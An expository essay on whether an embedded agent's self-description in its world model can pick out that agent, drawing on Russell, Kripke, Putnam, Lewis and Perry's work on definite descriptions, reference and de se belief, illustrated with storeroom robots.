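# Can an agent's description of itself, inside its own model of the world, pick out that agent?

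## The question, and what a description must do to pick out one thing

An agent that models the world it is part of has to appear somewhere in its own model. Philosophers of language have long asked how such an agent can tell which part of the model stands for itself, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently.

A robot in a storeroom gets its picture of the room from a ceiling camera. The picture has entries for three robots of the same make, each giving a position and a battery level. One of the batteries is nearly flat. To decide whether to drive to the charger, the robot has to work out which entry is its own, and none of them is labelled "you".

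Such a robot is an embedded agent, an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two invented characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. He never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than that environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and has no clean input and output channels. Her world model, the internal representation of how the world is and how it changes, therefore has to include her. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, resembles Alexei because it stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. It therefore has no entry for itself to find in its world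 model, and the problem arises only when someone asks how such an agent could locate its own sensors in a physical world.

*Embedded World-Models*, a companion text by the same two researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" to hypotheses that describe a world as if seen from outside. The camera's picture is close to such a view. It is the same whichever robot consults it, and it could be right in every detail without showing which robot is consulting it.

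An obvious remedy is for the robot to look for itself using a description, such as "the robot nearest the door" or "the robot with the dented wheel". But describing a thing, or saying what it is like, is different from identifying it, which means settling which thing one means. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how much describing a thing helps a speaker identify it, and most of what they found applies to the robot.

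### What the word "the" demands

In 1905 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting*, analysed phrases of the form "the F", which philosophers call definite descriptions. Someone who says "the author of *Waverley* was a man" asserts, on his analysis, that one and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that this one was a man. In modern notation "the F is G" becomes

∃x ( Fx ∧ ∀y ( Fy → y = x ) ∧ Gx )

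In words, the formula means that something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. It requires existence and uniqueness, so if nothing is F, or if several things are, "the F is G" is false whatever G is. "The present King of France is bald" is false because France has no king. "The son of So-and-so is G" is false when So-and-so has several sons, and Russell thought that speakers in such cases should strictly say "a son".

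A phrase can meet both conditions even if its user knows the thing it describes in no other way. Russell's example is the centre of mass of the solar system at a given instant. It is a definite point, and astronomers can say a good deal about it, but nobody is acquainted with it except through the description. Similarly, the robot could calculate many things about "the robot with the flattest battery" without having any other way of picking out that machine.

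In "On Referring" (1950), P. F. Strawson argued against Russell that referring is something speakers do with phrases, when they mention one particular person, object or event in order to make a statement about it. He counted "this", "Venice", "I" and "the table" alike among the expressions they use. He held that a statement about the King of France is neither true nor false, whereas Russell had called it false. He also raised the problem that Vergauwen and Lam (2002), in *Incomplete Descriptions*, introduce with the sentence "The table is covered with books". The world contains many tables, so "the table" fails Russell's uniqueness condition, yet a speaker standing in a study can easily get a listener to look at the right one, because something about the occasion narrows the choice. A robot could also narrow its search, by considering only the entries in its model for its own corner of the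 room, but it would already have to know which corner it is in, which is much of what it was trying to find out.

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that both men had overlooked a difference between two uses of the same phrase. If someone finds Smith brutally killed and exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane," the speaker means whoever did it. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. Later Jones stands trial for the murder, behaves oddly in the dock, and someone in the gallery makes the same remark about him. This is the referential use, in which the speaker already has Jones in mind and uses the description only to direct the audience's attention to him. If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the first speaker has called nobody insane, but the second has still called Jones insane.

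Orders show the difference as well. Suppose a householder sees a book and says, "Bring me the book on the table." A helper who finds it lying beside the table can still bring the right book. But if the householder has only heard that somebody put a book on an antique table, only a book on that table will do, and if there is none, nobody can carry out the order. Donnellan also describes a case in which a phrase fits someone the speaker isn't referring to. Suppose a speaker in 1960 predicted that the Republican presidential candidate in 1964 would be a conservative. The phrase "the Republican presidential candidate in 1964" denoted Barry Goldwater, but it would be odd to say that the speaker had been talking about him.

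A robot that searches a list for its own entry can use a description only attributively. To use one referentially, it would already have to have identified an entry some other way, and then it would have no need to search. So Russell's conditions apply in full. Donnellan thought that Russell's theory applied to the attributive use if it applied to anything. Philosophers later disputed whether a referential use changes the proposition that a sentence expresses, but Salmon notes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that they have no such dispute about attributive uses.

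A description can also fix a name's referent, the thing it stands for, without giving the name's meaning. Kripke draws this distinction in *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick S in Paris at a time t₀. We can still sensibly say that S might not have been a metre long at t₀, since somebody might have heated it. This would make no sense if "one metre" simply meant "the length of S at t₀". The definition used the stick once to pick out a certain length, and "one metre" then stands for that length even when we talk about situations in which the stick has a different one. Kripke calls an expression that keeps its referent in this way a rigid designator.

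The difference between abbreviating a description and using it to fix a referent matters for any agent that makes plans. Suppose a robot introduces the name R using the description "the robot nearest the charger", then asks what would happen if R drove to the far wall. If R is short for the description, then during the drive R comes to refer to whichever robot is now nearest the charger, and the plan ends up being about a different machine. If the description only fixed the referent at the start, R refers to the same robot throughout. An agent's term for itself has to work in this second way, because its plans are largely plans to change the properties it might have used to pick itself out. Kripke requires that the description fixing the referent not itself depend on the name, since that would be circular. He also doubted that descriptions fix referents very often. He held that most speakers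 get a name's referent through a chain of communication that runs back to whoever first gave the name.

### The symmetry test

Whether a unique description of an object exists depends on the model. A symmetry, or automorphism, of a model is a rearrangement of its objects that leaves every property and relation unchanged. If some symmetry moves an object, no description in the model's own vocabulary picks out that object alone.

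Suppose the storeroom model contains only three robots, standing in a row. We will call them A, B and C, but these names are not part of the model, whose only terms are "is a robot" and "stands next to". B stands next to both A and C, which do not stand next to each other. If we swap A and C and leave B in place, "A stands next to B" becomes "C stands next to B", which was already true, and vice versa. A and C are still not neighbours. The swap preserves every property and relation, so it is a symmetry. It is the only symmetry other than leaving every robot where it is, because B is the only robot with two neighbours and so cannot trade places with another.

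B therefore has a description of its own, "the robot with two neighbours". But "the robot with one neighbour" and "the robot next to the robot with two neighbours" each fit both A and C. Any description in this vocabulary that fits A also fits C, so none meets Russell's uniqueness condition for A. By the definition of a symmetry, exchanging A and C does not change the truth value of a simple statement such as "x stands next to y". Statements that combine simple ones with "not", "and" and "or" must then also keep their truth values. So must statements with "some" and "every", because the exchange reshuffles the same three objects and leaves none out.

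If we next put a red lamp on A and add "has a red lamp" to the vocabulary, the exchange is no longer a symmetry, because it would move A to the place of C, which has no lamp. Only the idle rearrangement is left. A can now be described as "the robot with the red lamp", and C as "the robot with one neighbour and no lamp", though nothing about C has changed. With this one fact added, each of the three robots has its own description. A lamp on B instead would leave the symmetry intact, because the exchange keeps B where it is, and so would a lamp on each of A and C.

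For a finite model with a finite vocabulary, the converse also holds, so an object that every symmetry leaves in place always has a unique description. That description states every fact in the model with variables in place of the objects, adds that nothing else exists, and leaves open only the variable for the object in question. Anything that satisfies it occupies the same position in the whole pattern as the object does, so some symmetry carries the object to it. If no symmetry moves the object, only the object fits. The converse can fail for infinite models. The real numbers with addition and multiplication have no symmetry except the one that leaves every number in place, but there are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so most of them have no unique description.

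The relation "to the left of" can separate A from C only if the model includes a fixed direction or a landmark, because left for an observer on one side of the row is right for an observer on the other. Either addition would be an asymmetric fact, like the lamp. A real file would also number its entries, and A might be entry 1. A programmer could use that number as a name for the entry, but the robot would still have to work out whether it is the one that entry 1 describes.

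Strawson discusses a larger-scale version of this problem in *Individuals*. As *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (Bayne, 2005) presents it, two or more things could always satisfy the same description, although a rich description rarely gives cause for doubt in practice. Suppose a distant region of the universe exactly duplicates this one. Swapping the two regions is then a symmetry, and adding detail to the description doesn't help because every detail has a duplicate. Strawson's solution is to tie the description to a particular that the speaker can point at, as in "the robot next to this charger". The word "this" adds no property to the model, and the pointing determines what it refers to. Kripke makes a related point about tables. If someone insists on describing a situation purely by its qualities, we can no longer ask whether a table in it would be this table, because "all reference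 to objects, as opposed to qualities, has disappeared".

### A description that fits, and an agent that does not notice

So a self-description may fail because nothing fits it or because several things do. It may also fail when it fits only the agent, if the agent does not take the thing described to be itself. In the earlier example of the row with the lamp on A, the lamp could be on top of A's casing, where A's own sensors cannot reach. According to A's model, the robot with the red lamp has a flat battery, and A has a rule that a robot with a flat battery should drive to the charger. A correctly concludes that the robot with the red lamp should drive to the charger, but it stays where it is because it does not take itself to be that robot.

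Even if all three robots had the same complete and accurate file, none could work out from the file alone which robot it is. A should conclude that it is the robot with the lamp, B that it is the one in the middle, and C that it is the one at the unlit end. If the answer followed from the file, all three would reach the same answer and two would be wrong. Each robot needs something the shared file lacks, such as its own sensor readings and a way to match them to an entry.

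Russell's puzzle about George IV is similar. The king wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Exactly one man wrote the novel and that man was Scott, so the description meets both of Russell's conditions, but the king could still wonder whether it described Scott. That is a different question from whether Scott was Scott. Russell also cites "thou art the man" as a statement of identity that someone might have reason to make. In the biblical story, King David hears about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, and he angrily passes sentence on the culprit before the prophet Nathan tells him, "Thou art the man."

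Until that moment, David lacked a belief *de se*, a belief about oneself as oneself. Suppose a robot believes that the robot with the red lamp is on fire, and it is that robot. Unless it also has the *de se* belief "I am on fire", it may carry on stacking boxes. Such beliefs usually involve reflexive designators, which are words or symbols such as "I", "here" and "now" that refer to something by who uses them, or where or when they are used, without describing it.

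What a word such as "I" refers to depends on the difference between type and token. A type is a pattern that can occur many times, such as a word or a program. A token is one occurrence of it, such as one run of the program on one machine. If three robots run the same program and the program contains the symbol "I", each run has its own token of that one type, and each token stands for a different robot. What a description denotes can also depend on the occasion. *The Ambiguity of Definite Descriptions* adapts Russell's definition so that a token of a description denotes an object if that object, and nothing else, satisfies the token, which may depend on the context. A token of "the present King of France" from 1700 denotes Louis XIV, and one from 1905 denotes nobody.

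An agent can also have the word "I" without having a description that picks out only itself. In the row without the lamp, nothing in the model's vocabulary singles out A, but a token of "I" in A's program still stands for A and no other robot. That token can affect where A drives only if it is connected to A's sensors and motors.

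## A name defined as whatever it refers to

Suppose the storeroom robot's world model has an entry labelled SELF, and the programmer defines the label as "the thing that SELF stands for". This definition is true of whatever SELF stands for. It requires no sensors or landmarks, but it doesn't help the robot find its own entry.

The philosopher William Kneale proposed something similar for ordinary names in "Modality, De Dicto and De Re" (1962). He held that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". He pointed out that it may be informative to tell someone that the most famous Greek philosopher was called Socrates, but it is trivial to say that Socrates was called Socrates. He thought this was because nobody can understand the first "Socrates" in the second statement without already knowing that it means "the individual called 'Socrates'".

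Kripke replied that this argument proves too much. The statement that horses are called "horses" is just as trifling, but that doesn't show that "horse" means "the animal called a 'horse'". Anyone who knows how we use "is called" can tell that "quarks are called 'quarks'" expresses a truth if "quark" means anything, even without knowing what a quark is.

Kripke's main objection was that the proposal is circular. If we ask whom a speaker means by "Socrates", we learn only that he means the man he calls "Socrates", which is just the man he means. Kripke imagines someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk", which doesn't settle whom the name refers to. Both definitions break Kripke's rule against circularity, which excludes any property that involves reference in a way we can never eliminate.

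### When "called" is harmless

Many definitions mention reference without breaking this rule. Kneale wrote "was called", and Kripke granted that in the past tense the proposal isn't circular. A speaker today can decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name, because the Greeks had their own ways of settling whom they meant, such as pointing at him. But then it is no longer trivial that Socrates was called "Socrates", and Kneale's argument for the proposal depended on its being trivial. The corresponding statement about Isaiah is false, since the prophet wouldn't have recognised the name.

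The people who already use the name must also use it for only one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on names notes that "Socrates", understood generically, applies to roughly everybody called "Socrates". To meet Russell's uniqueness condition, the description has to mention particular speakers or a particular occasion.

If a dispatcher already uses the radio address R7 for one machine, a robot can define R7 as "the robot that the dispatcher calls R7", and the name will refer to that machine. But if the dispatcher uses R7 for whichever machine the robot calls R7, the address refers to nothing, even though neither of them defines the name by their own use of it. For R7 to refer to a machine, the robot or the dispatcher has to pick out that machine in some other way.

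A circular definition can also be harmless if it refers back to an earlier value. In many programming languages, the line "x = x + 1" makes the computer add one to the old value of x and store the result as the new value. This works as an instruction, although no number satisfies the line as an equation. Likewise, a robot can follow the instruction "let SELF stand for whatever it stood for a moment ago", which keeps the referent the same if there is one. Speaks (2005), in *Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, separates how a name first gets its referent from how speakers keep it. In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has no such intention. "The thing that SELF stands for" could serve as a rule for keeping a referent, but it can't supply the first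 one.

### Three circular phrases

When a single speaker uses a circular description at a single moment, we can treat it as an equation. If x is the thing the phrase denotes and f is the function the phrase applies to x, then x must satisfy x = f(x). Mathematicians call a solution a fixed point of f, because f leaves it unchanged.

For "the number this phrase denotes", the equation is x = x. If the phrase denotes 7, then 7 fits the description, and the same is true of every other number, so the description fails Russell's uniqueness condition. The definition of SELF has the same fault, because the robot fits it if SELF stands for the robot, and the charger fits it if SELF stands for the charger.

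If "one more than the number this phrase denotes" denotes a number x, then x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays constructed a formal counterpart of this phrase in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1939). They used a term h, defined as the referent of h plus one, to show that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't contain a function that gives the referent of each of the theory's terms. With such a function, the theory would prove that some number equals its own successor. Priest (1997) revisited their result in *On a Paradox of Hilbert and Bernays*. Philosophers disagree about h much as they do about "This sentence is false". Some who give up the law of excluded middle deny that h has a referent, while some who, like Priest, accept certain contradictions hold that it has more than one.

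The third phrase is "half the sum of ten and the number this phrase denotes". Its equation is x = (10 + x)/2. Doubling both sides gives 2x = 10 + x, and subtracting x gives x = 10, so ten is the only number that fits.

All three phrases are circular in the same way, but every number fits the first, none fits the second and only 10 fits the third. So we can't tell from the circularity alone whether exactly one thing fits. "Glunk" fails to pick out one person because everyone fits its definition.

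### Whether a unique solution is enough

It is consistent to say that the third phrase denotes 10, but equally consistent to say that it denotes nothing. If it denotes nothing, there is nothing to add to ten, so the sum has no value and the phrase still denotes nothing. We can describe the solution 10 without mentioning denotation, as "the number equal to half the sum of ten and itself", and that description certainly denotes 10. This may seem to meet Kripke's demand that we be able to eliminate the notion of reference, but we reached the solution by assuming that the original phrase denoted some number.

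Kripke's later work on truth suggests a way to choose between the two. In "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975), he assigned truth values in stages. "Snow is white" gets its value first because it doesn't contain the word "true". "'Snow is white' is true" can get one next, followed by sentences about that sentence. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it gets a value at some stage. "This sentence is true" never gets one, because it would need to have one already.

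The same method works for denotation. "Six" gets a referent at the first stage, and "the number denoted by 'six'" gets one at the second. The half-sum phrase can get a referent at any stage only if it already had one at the stage before, so it never gets one. By this test, it and the other two circular phrases are ungrounded.

This may be too strict. The sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is ungrounded, but it can't consistently be false. If it were false, its negation would be true, which would make the sentence true. Kripke allowed an ungrounded sentence to have an "intrinsic" value, roughly one that conflicts with no other acceptable assignment. By a similar standard, the half-sum phrase could denote 10. But SELF would still have no referent, because assigning it the robot conflicts with assigning it the charger.

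A program that evaluates the half-sum phrase by first looking up the phrase's own value never finishes. If it instead starts from a guess of 0 and applies the rule repeatedly, it gets 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, halving the remaining distance to 10 at each step. Any other starting number also leads towards 10. With the plus-one phrase, the guesses grow without limit. With SELF, the guess never changes, so the result is whatever starting value the programmer chose.

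### Phrases that depend on one another

Simmons, in *Reference and paradox*, describes a phrase whose failure to denote seems to give it a referent. Someone who believes he is in the room next door writes three expressions on the board in room 213: "pi", "six" and "the sum of the numbers denoted by expressions on the board in room 213". If the third expression denotes a number k, then k = π + 6 + k, which is impossible, so it denotes no number. But then "pi" and "six" are the only expressions on the board that denote numbers, and their sum is π + 6. Anyone who has reasoned this far can use the same words as the third expression to refer to π + 6.

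Simmons explains this by a change of context. Once we recognise that the phrase on the board is defective, we use "denotes" in a slightly different way, and in that use the phrase does denote π + 6. He finds such defects by drawing a tree in which each phrase branches to the phrases whose referents it depends on. "Pi" and "six" have no branches, but the third phrase branches back to itself endlessly. The half-sum phrase would have an endless branch too, so the tree would mark it as defective even though its equation has exactly one solution.

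A phrase can depend on itself without mentioning itself. Berry's paradox concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". The phrase has eighteen syllables, so if it names that integer, the integer is nameable in eighteen. The phrase depends on itself because it is one of the phrases that "nameable" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference calls a definition impredicative if it depends in this way on a collection that includes the thing it defines. The same trouble could arise in the robot's model. Suppose a broom is the only object in the storeroom without an entry, and the programmer adds an entry for "the object that no entry in this model stands for". If the new entry stands for the broom, the description no longer fits the broom, but if it doesn't, the broom is the only thing the description fits.

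Simmons also constructs a paradox with no circle. Imagine an endless list in which every phrase reads "one plus the greatest positive integer denoted by a phrase below", where we count the greatest as 0 if no phrase below denotes a positive integer. Suppose some phrase denotes 3. Then a phrase below it denotes 2, one below that denotes 1, and no phrase further down denotes a positive integer. But the next phrase down must then denote one plus 0, which is 1, a contradiction. The same argument works for any other positive integer, so no phrase on the list denotes a positive integer. But then every phrase denotes one plus 0, which is 1. Each phrase depends only on later ones, so there is no circle, but none of the phrases is grounded.

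### A model whose terms define one another

A programmer could define all the entries in terms of one another instead of defining SELF by itself. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives an example where this works. A detective supposes that Jack the Ripper did certain things, Jill the Slasher did others, and the two were related in a certain way. If exactly one couple fits, that fixes what both names refer to. But the detective states his theory in words that already have referents. Lewis calls introducing terms this way local descriptivism. Global descriptivism introduces every term at once through a single total theory, with no older words to rely on.

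The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that under those conditions reshuffled referents fit a theory just as well. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes the simplest version, in which a rearrangement of the world's objects could make "cat" apply to cherries. Two objects are enough to show how it works. Suppose the storeroom contains one robot and one charger, and the model's theory consists of the sentences "SELF is a robot", "DOCK is a charger" and "SELF drives toward DOCK". We can assign referents in two ways:

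| Term in the model | Original assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | the robot | the charger |
| DOCK | the charger | the robot |
| "is a robot" | applies to the robot | applies to the charger |
| "is a charger" | applies to the charger | applies to the robot |
| "drives toward" | holds from robot to charger | holds from charger to robot |

Under the swapped assignment, SELF stands for the charger and "is a robot" applies to the charger, so "SELF is a robot" is still true. "SELF drives toward DOCK" is also still true, and "DOCK drives toward SELF" is false under both assignments. Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, so every compound sentence does too, as with a symmetry.

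The symmetry test moves the objects but leaves the predicates as they are. This model passes that test because only one of its two objects is a robot, so each has a unique description. Putnam's argument still applies because it moves the predicates along with the objects. If we put a red lamp on the robot and added "SELF has a red lamp" to the theory, we could let "has a red lamp" apply to the charger.

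Lewis points out that if referents only have to make the total theory true, almost any consistent theory will be true. Suppose the robot is driving away from the charger. "SELF drives toward DOCK" is still true if "drives toward" can refer to any relation the robot has to the charger, including driving away from it. A consistent theory could be false only if it were wrong about how many things exist. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something else must constrain reference.

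In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) let terms for observable things keep their usual referents and required the theory to agree with every correct observation. Many ways of assigning referents to the remaining terms still fit. If the theory only has to predict sense data correctly, even "cat" and "dog" have no settled referents. Putnam raised the same problem for the idea that the brain is a computer with an inner language, "mentalese". If the brain's understanding of mentalese is just a program, and the program refers only to what is inside the computer, it is unclear how any mentalese predicate comes to apply to things outside. The robot's SELF entry has the same problem.

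Someone outside the system could interpret its model. *Referencing the Unreferencable*, a forum post, describes a manager watching an artificial human in a closed simulated world. The artificial human can put a general description of itself into its own model, and the manager can recognise who it describes. But like the Greeks who called a man Socrates, the manager can help settle what the description refers to only if something else has already fixed what the manager's own thoughts refer to.

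### Causes and "just more theory"

Many philosophers would say the missing constraint is causal. In their view, "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, have the right causal connection to our uses of the word. SELF would then refer to the robot because the robot's own sensors update that entry and its motors respond to it.

Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". Suppose we add the predicate "updates the SELF entry", which is true of the robot, and the sentence "SELF updates the SELF entry". Under the swapped assignment, the predicate is true of the charger and SELF refers to the charger, so the sentence is still true. Putnam found it as puzzling how "causes" could have a definite referent as how "cat" could.

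Lewis answered that an assignment can make a statement of the causal constraint true without obeying the constraint. The constraint requires SELF to refer to whatever actually updates the entry. The swapped assignment makes the statement true but violates the constraint, because it makes SELF refer to the charger, which doesn't update anything.

Lewis thought Putnam's reply seemed strong partly because of the rules of debate. A sceptic asks how words get their referents, then asks the same about the words in the answer. The defender can never win, but the original answer may still be correct, and its words may have referents because of the constraint they describe. Lewis also blamed the idea that we decide how reference works. If we did, a constraint would only be another thing we had said. "Referring isn't just something we do," he wrote. The University of Manchester (2017) describes a letter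 in which Lewis later conceded that probably neither side could defeat the other without arguing in a circle. Even so, his distinction shows that Putnam's reply doesn't refute the causal constraint, though it doesn't show which constraint is correct.

Lewis preferred a constraint based on the referents. Some things and classes are more natural than others. For example, the class of silver things is more natural than the class of green things, and a cat is more natural than an object made up of his coffee, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He held that the correct assignment strikes the best balance between making the theory true and choosing natural referents. *Lewis on magnetism* explains that the purpose was to let some sentences be false that would otherwise come out true.

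Naturalness helps less in fixing what SELF refers to. In the two-object model, the swapped assignment makes "is a robot" apply to chargers and "drives toward" mean "is approached by", and these interpretations are about as natural as the originals. In the storeroom with three robots of the same make, the robots are equally natural referents. Lewis's constraint could stop SELF from referring to an odd collection of parts, but something else, such as a causal connection, would have to determine which robot it refers to.

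A causal account must also specify which cause matters, and even a description such as "the cause of this very symbol" doesn't do that. Putnam discusses the view that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. He notes that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. In the storeroom, the ceiling camera supplies the positions and battery levels in every entry. If SELF stood for the main source of the information filed under it, it would stand for the camera.

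## A man who reads his own biography without recognising himself

Suppose that causal connections, or something else, have settled what every term in an agent's model refers to, and that one description in the model fits only the agent. The agent may still not know that it fits the description. *Frege on Demonstratives* (Perry, 1977) illustrates this with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac wandering around a library at Stanford University. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He believes many truths about Rudolf Lingens, but he doesn't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five, floor six".

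Lingens is reading a biography that fits exactly one man, himself, so the description meets Russell's conditions. The robot with the lamp on its casing was in a similar position, but its file was short. Lingens's biography is as long as anyone could want, and he still doesn't recognise himself in it. Ismael and Pollock (2006) use the case in *So You Think You Exist?* to argue that a robot needs an "I". They imagine him reading that Lingens once woke in that library with amnesia, and feeling sorry for the man.

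Perry took such cases from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. In *"Borges and I" and "I"* (2007), he retells one about a soldier, George H., who performs heroic deeds in battle, then falls into a gully, hits his head and loses both his dog tags and his memory. Nobody can identify him. He uses his veteran's benefits to study history, and for his thesis he writes a biography of the famous war hero George H. He may know more about George H. than anyone else alive, but he doesn't know that he is George H.

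### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, uses a story about himself to show how recognising oneself can change what one does. He once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

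He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief can't explain why he stopped. The obvious explanation is that he came to believe "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, philosophers' usual term for a reflexive designator. Perry calls it essential because the explanation fails if we replace it with another expression for the same man. If he had come to believe only that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that extra belief contains the indexical again. Any name will do with a suitable extra belief, so "De Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his stopping equally well if he believed he was de Gaulle.

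Even if the shopper has some description of himself in mind each time he thinks "I", perhaps a different one each time, he must also believe that he is the person described. Perry's example is "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". This description might not fit the shopper, because he might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true, even though his belief about the bearded philosopher was false.

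Pointing at a man doesn't guarantee that you recognise him as yourself either. Suppose there are mirrors at both ends of the counter, and the shopper sees a man with a leaking sack, points and says, "He is making a mess." He is pointing at his own reflection, so he has a true belief about the right man without needing a description. But he still pushes his cart faster to catch the man. Pointing was Strawson's remedy for duplicates, and here it settles which man the shopper means, but the shopper still doesn't know that he is that man.

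Perry had used an example with two people and a bear. If each of them thinks "A bear is about to attack me", both roll up in a ball and keep still, although they are thinking about different people. If both think that the bear is about to attack the first person, the first rolls up and the second runs for help. Their behaviour depends on how each of them thinks of the victim, so we can't predict it from knowing who the victim is.

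### Two gods and two spheres

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains how Lingens could find out who he is. Lingens can look around as well as read, so he knows that he is in a certain perceptual situation. If he reads enough, he may learn that exactly one person in the world is in that situation and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. He can then conclude that he is Rudolf Lingens, but only because one of his premises, that he is in that situation, was already a belief about himself as himself.

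Lewis then imagines two gods who have no such premise. They know every fact about their world. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which one he is. Lewis suggests they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

If the gods changed places, the one who throws manna would live on the coldest mountain. That would be a different state of affairs, so the exchange fails the symmetry test, and duplication isn't the cause of the gods' trouble. Each god has a description that fits him alone. He knows that exactly one god fits it, but not whether he is that god.

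In "The Identity of Indiscernibles" (1952), the philosopher Max Black described a universe in which no description fits one thing alone. It contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. Each is also the same distance from a sphere just like it, so their relations don't distinguish them. Black wanted to show that two things can share all their properties without being the same thing. When one speaker in Black's dialogue proposes to name the spheres, the other asks which he means to name first. An observer inside the universe could point at one, but his presence would make the spheres differ. Strawson raises the same difficulty on a larger scale with a duplicated region of the universe, which he calls "massive reduplication".

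Suppose a god lives on each of Black's spheres and the gods are exactly alike too. Every description that fits one god also fits the other, so if each knows all his own qualities, neither can learn more about himself by learning which description fits him. Lewis's gods, by contrast, can be ignorant of their positions because the positions differ.

If a meteor is about to strike one of the spheres, the symmetry is gone, and "the god whose sphere the meteor will strike" fits exactly one god. But if neither god can see the meteor coming, each may know that it will strike one of them and still wonder whether he is the one. So a duplicate can leave an agent unsure which of the two it is, even if the duplicate matches the agent only in what the agent can tell about itself. Lewis describes possible worlds where several men are lost in libraries. All of them have every property that Lingens believes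 he has, but only some find their way out. In such a world, Lingens wants to be one of the men who get out. He can't express that wish as a preference for the world as a whole, because the world also contains the men who stay lost.

Massive reduplication also shows that an agent can sometimes manage without a unique description of itself. Suppose a distant region contains a second Stanford library and a second Lingens reading the same words. Any purely qualitative description that fits one man fits the other. Yet each can look around, work out that he is in aisle five, and follow the plan of the building to the exit, because when he thinks "I" and "this aisle" he refers to himself and his own surroundings. Perry's original Lingens does have a unique description, but he can't use it because he doesn't recognise himself in it.

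### What "he himself" adds

Lewis illustrates Castañeda's position with the sentence "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire", where "he" means "he himself". Replacing "he" with "the editor of *Soul*" changes what the sentence reports, because a man may know that the editor is a millionaire without knowing that he is the editor. Using his name would also change it, since he might, like the amnesiacs, not know that the name is his. Castañeda concluded that we can't eliminate this "he himself" from reports of what people know about themselves.

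Alberts, in *Reflexivity in First-Person Reference*, uses the phrase "he himself" to test for genuine first-person uses of "I". A man notices bald patches while shaving and says, "I am losing my moustache." We can report that he knows that he himself is losing his moustache. A famous scientist, watching a play about himself, whispers the same words to a companion when the lead actor's false moustache begins to slip. The same report about the scientist would be wrong, because he is talking about the actor.

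Castañeda also thought that a theory of what "I" and "here" refer to leaves something out. Alberts discusses an heiress, locked in the trunk of a car by kidnappers, who says, "Well, here I am now," without knowing where she is or what time it is. In David Kaplan's theory, "here" and "now" still refer to her actual place and time. Castañeda objected that this misses the truth she is aware of in her own experience. Alberts replies that the heiress's experience makes no difference to what her sentence refers to. That seems right about the sentence, but Lingens's "I" refers to Lingens throughout his stay in the library, so a theory of reference alone can't explain what he learns when he finds out who he is.

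### Perry's belief states

The German logician Gottlob Frege thought that each person has a primitive way of thinking of himself that nobody else can grasp. If so, Lingens lacks a private thought that no biographer could have written down. Perry answers that even if only he knows about some feature of himself, other people may have it too. Similarly, he may be the only person who has noticed that a certain pen is scratchy, but "the scratchy thing" doesn't single out that pen, since other things may be scratchy. Frege would also need a private thought for every moment, because someone can know all along that a meeting starts at noon on 15 September 1976 and still miss it by not realising that it starts now.

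Perry's own solution separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Competent speakers know a rule for each indexical that determines what it refers to on a given occasion. "Today" refers to the day on which someone uses it, and "I" refers to whoever is speaking. All the shoppers who have ever been ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which explains why the considerate ones look in their carts. But each shopper's belief is about a different person, himself, and is true only if that person is making a mess.

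Perry's account therefore doesn't need private thoughts. As Perry points out, other people can share his belief about the man with the torn sack, and they can also be in the state that goes with the sentence "I am making a mess". But only John Perry gets that belief about John Perry by being in that state.

### Lewis's centred worlds

Lewis had previously held that people believe propositions, which he understood as sets of possible worlds. The proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of worlds where it does, and believing it means ruling out the others. The two gods have ruled out every world but their own, yet neither knows where in it he lives. Lewis therefore replaced propositions with properties that believers ascribe to themselves. Someone who believes that the glue dissolves ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. A god who finds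 out where he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. No proposition corresponds to this property, because the other god lives in the same world and lacks it.

Philosophers often state this view in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a pair ⟨w, a⟩, in which w is a possible world and a, the centre, is an individual who exists in w. Many philosophers add a time. A property is then a set of such pairs, and the property that corresponds to a proposition P is

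{ ⟨w, a⟩ : w ∈ P and a exists in w }

This set contains either all the inhabitants of a world or none of them.

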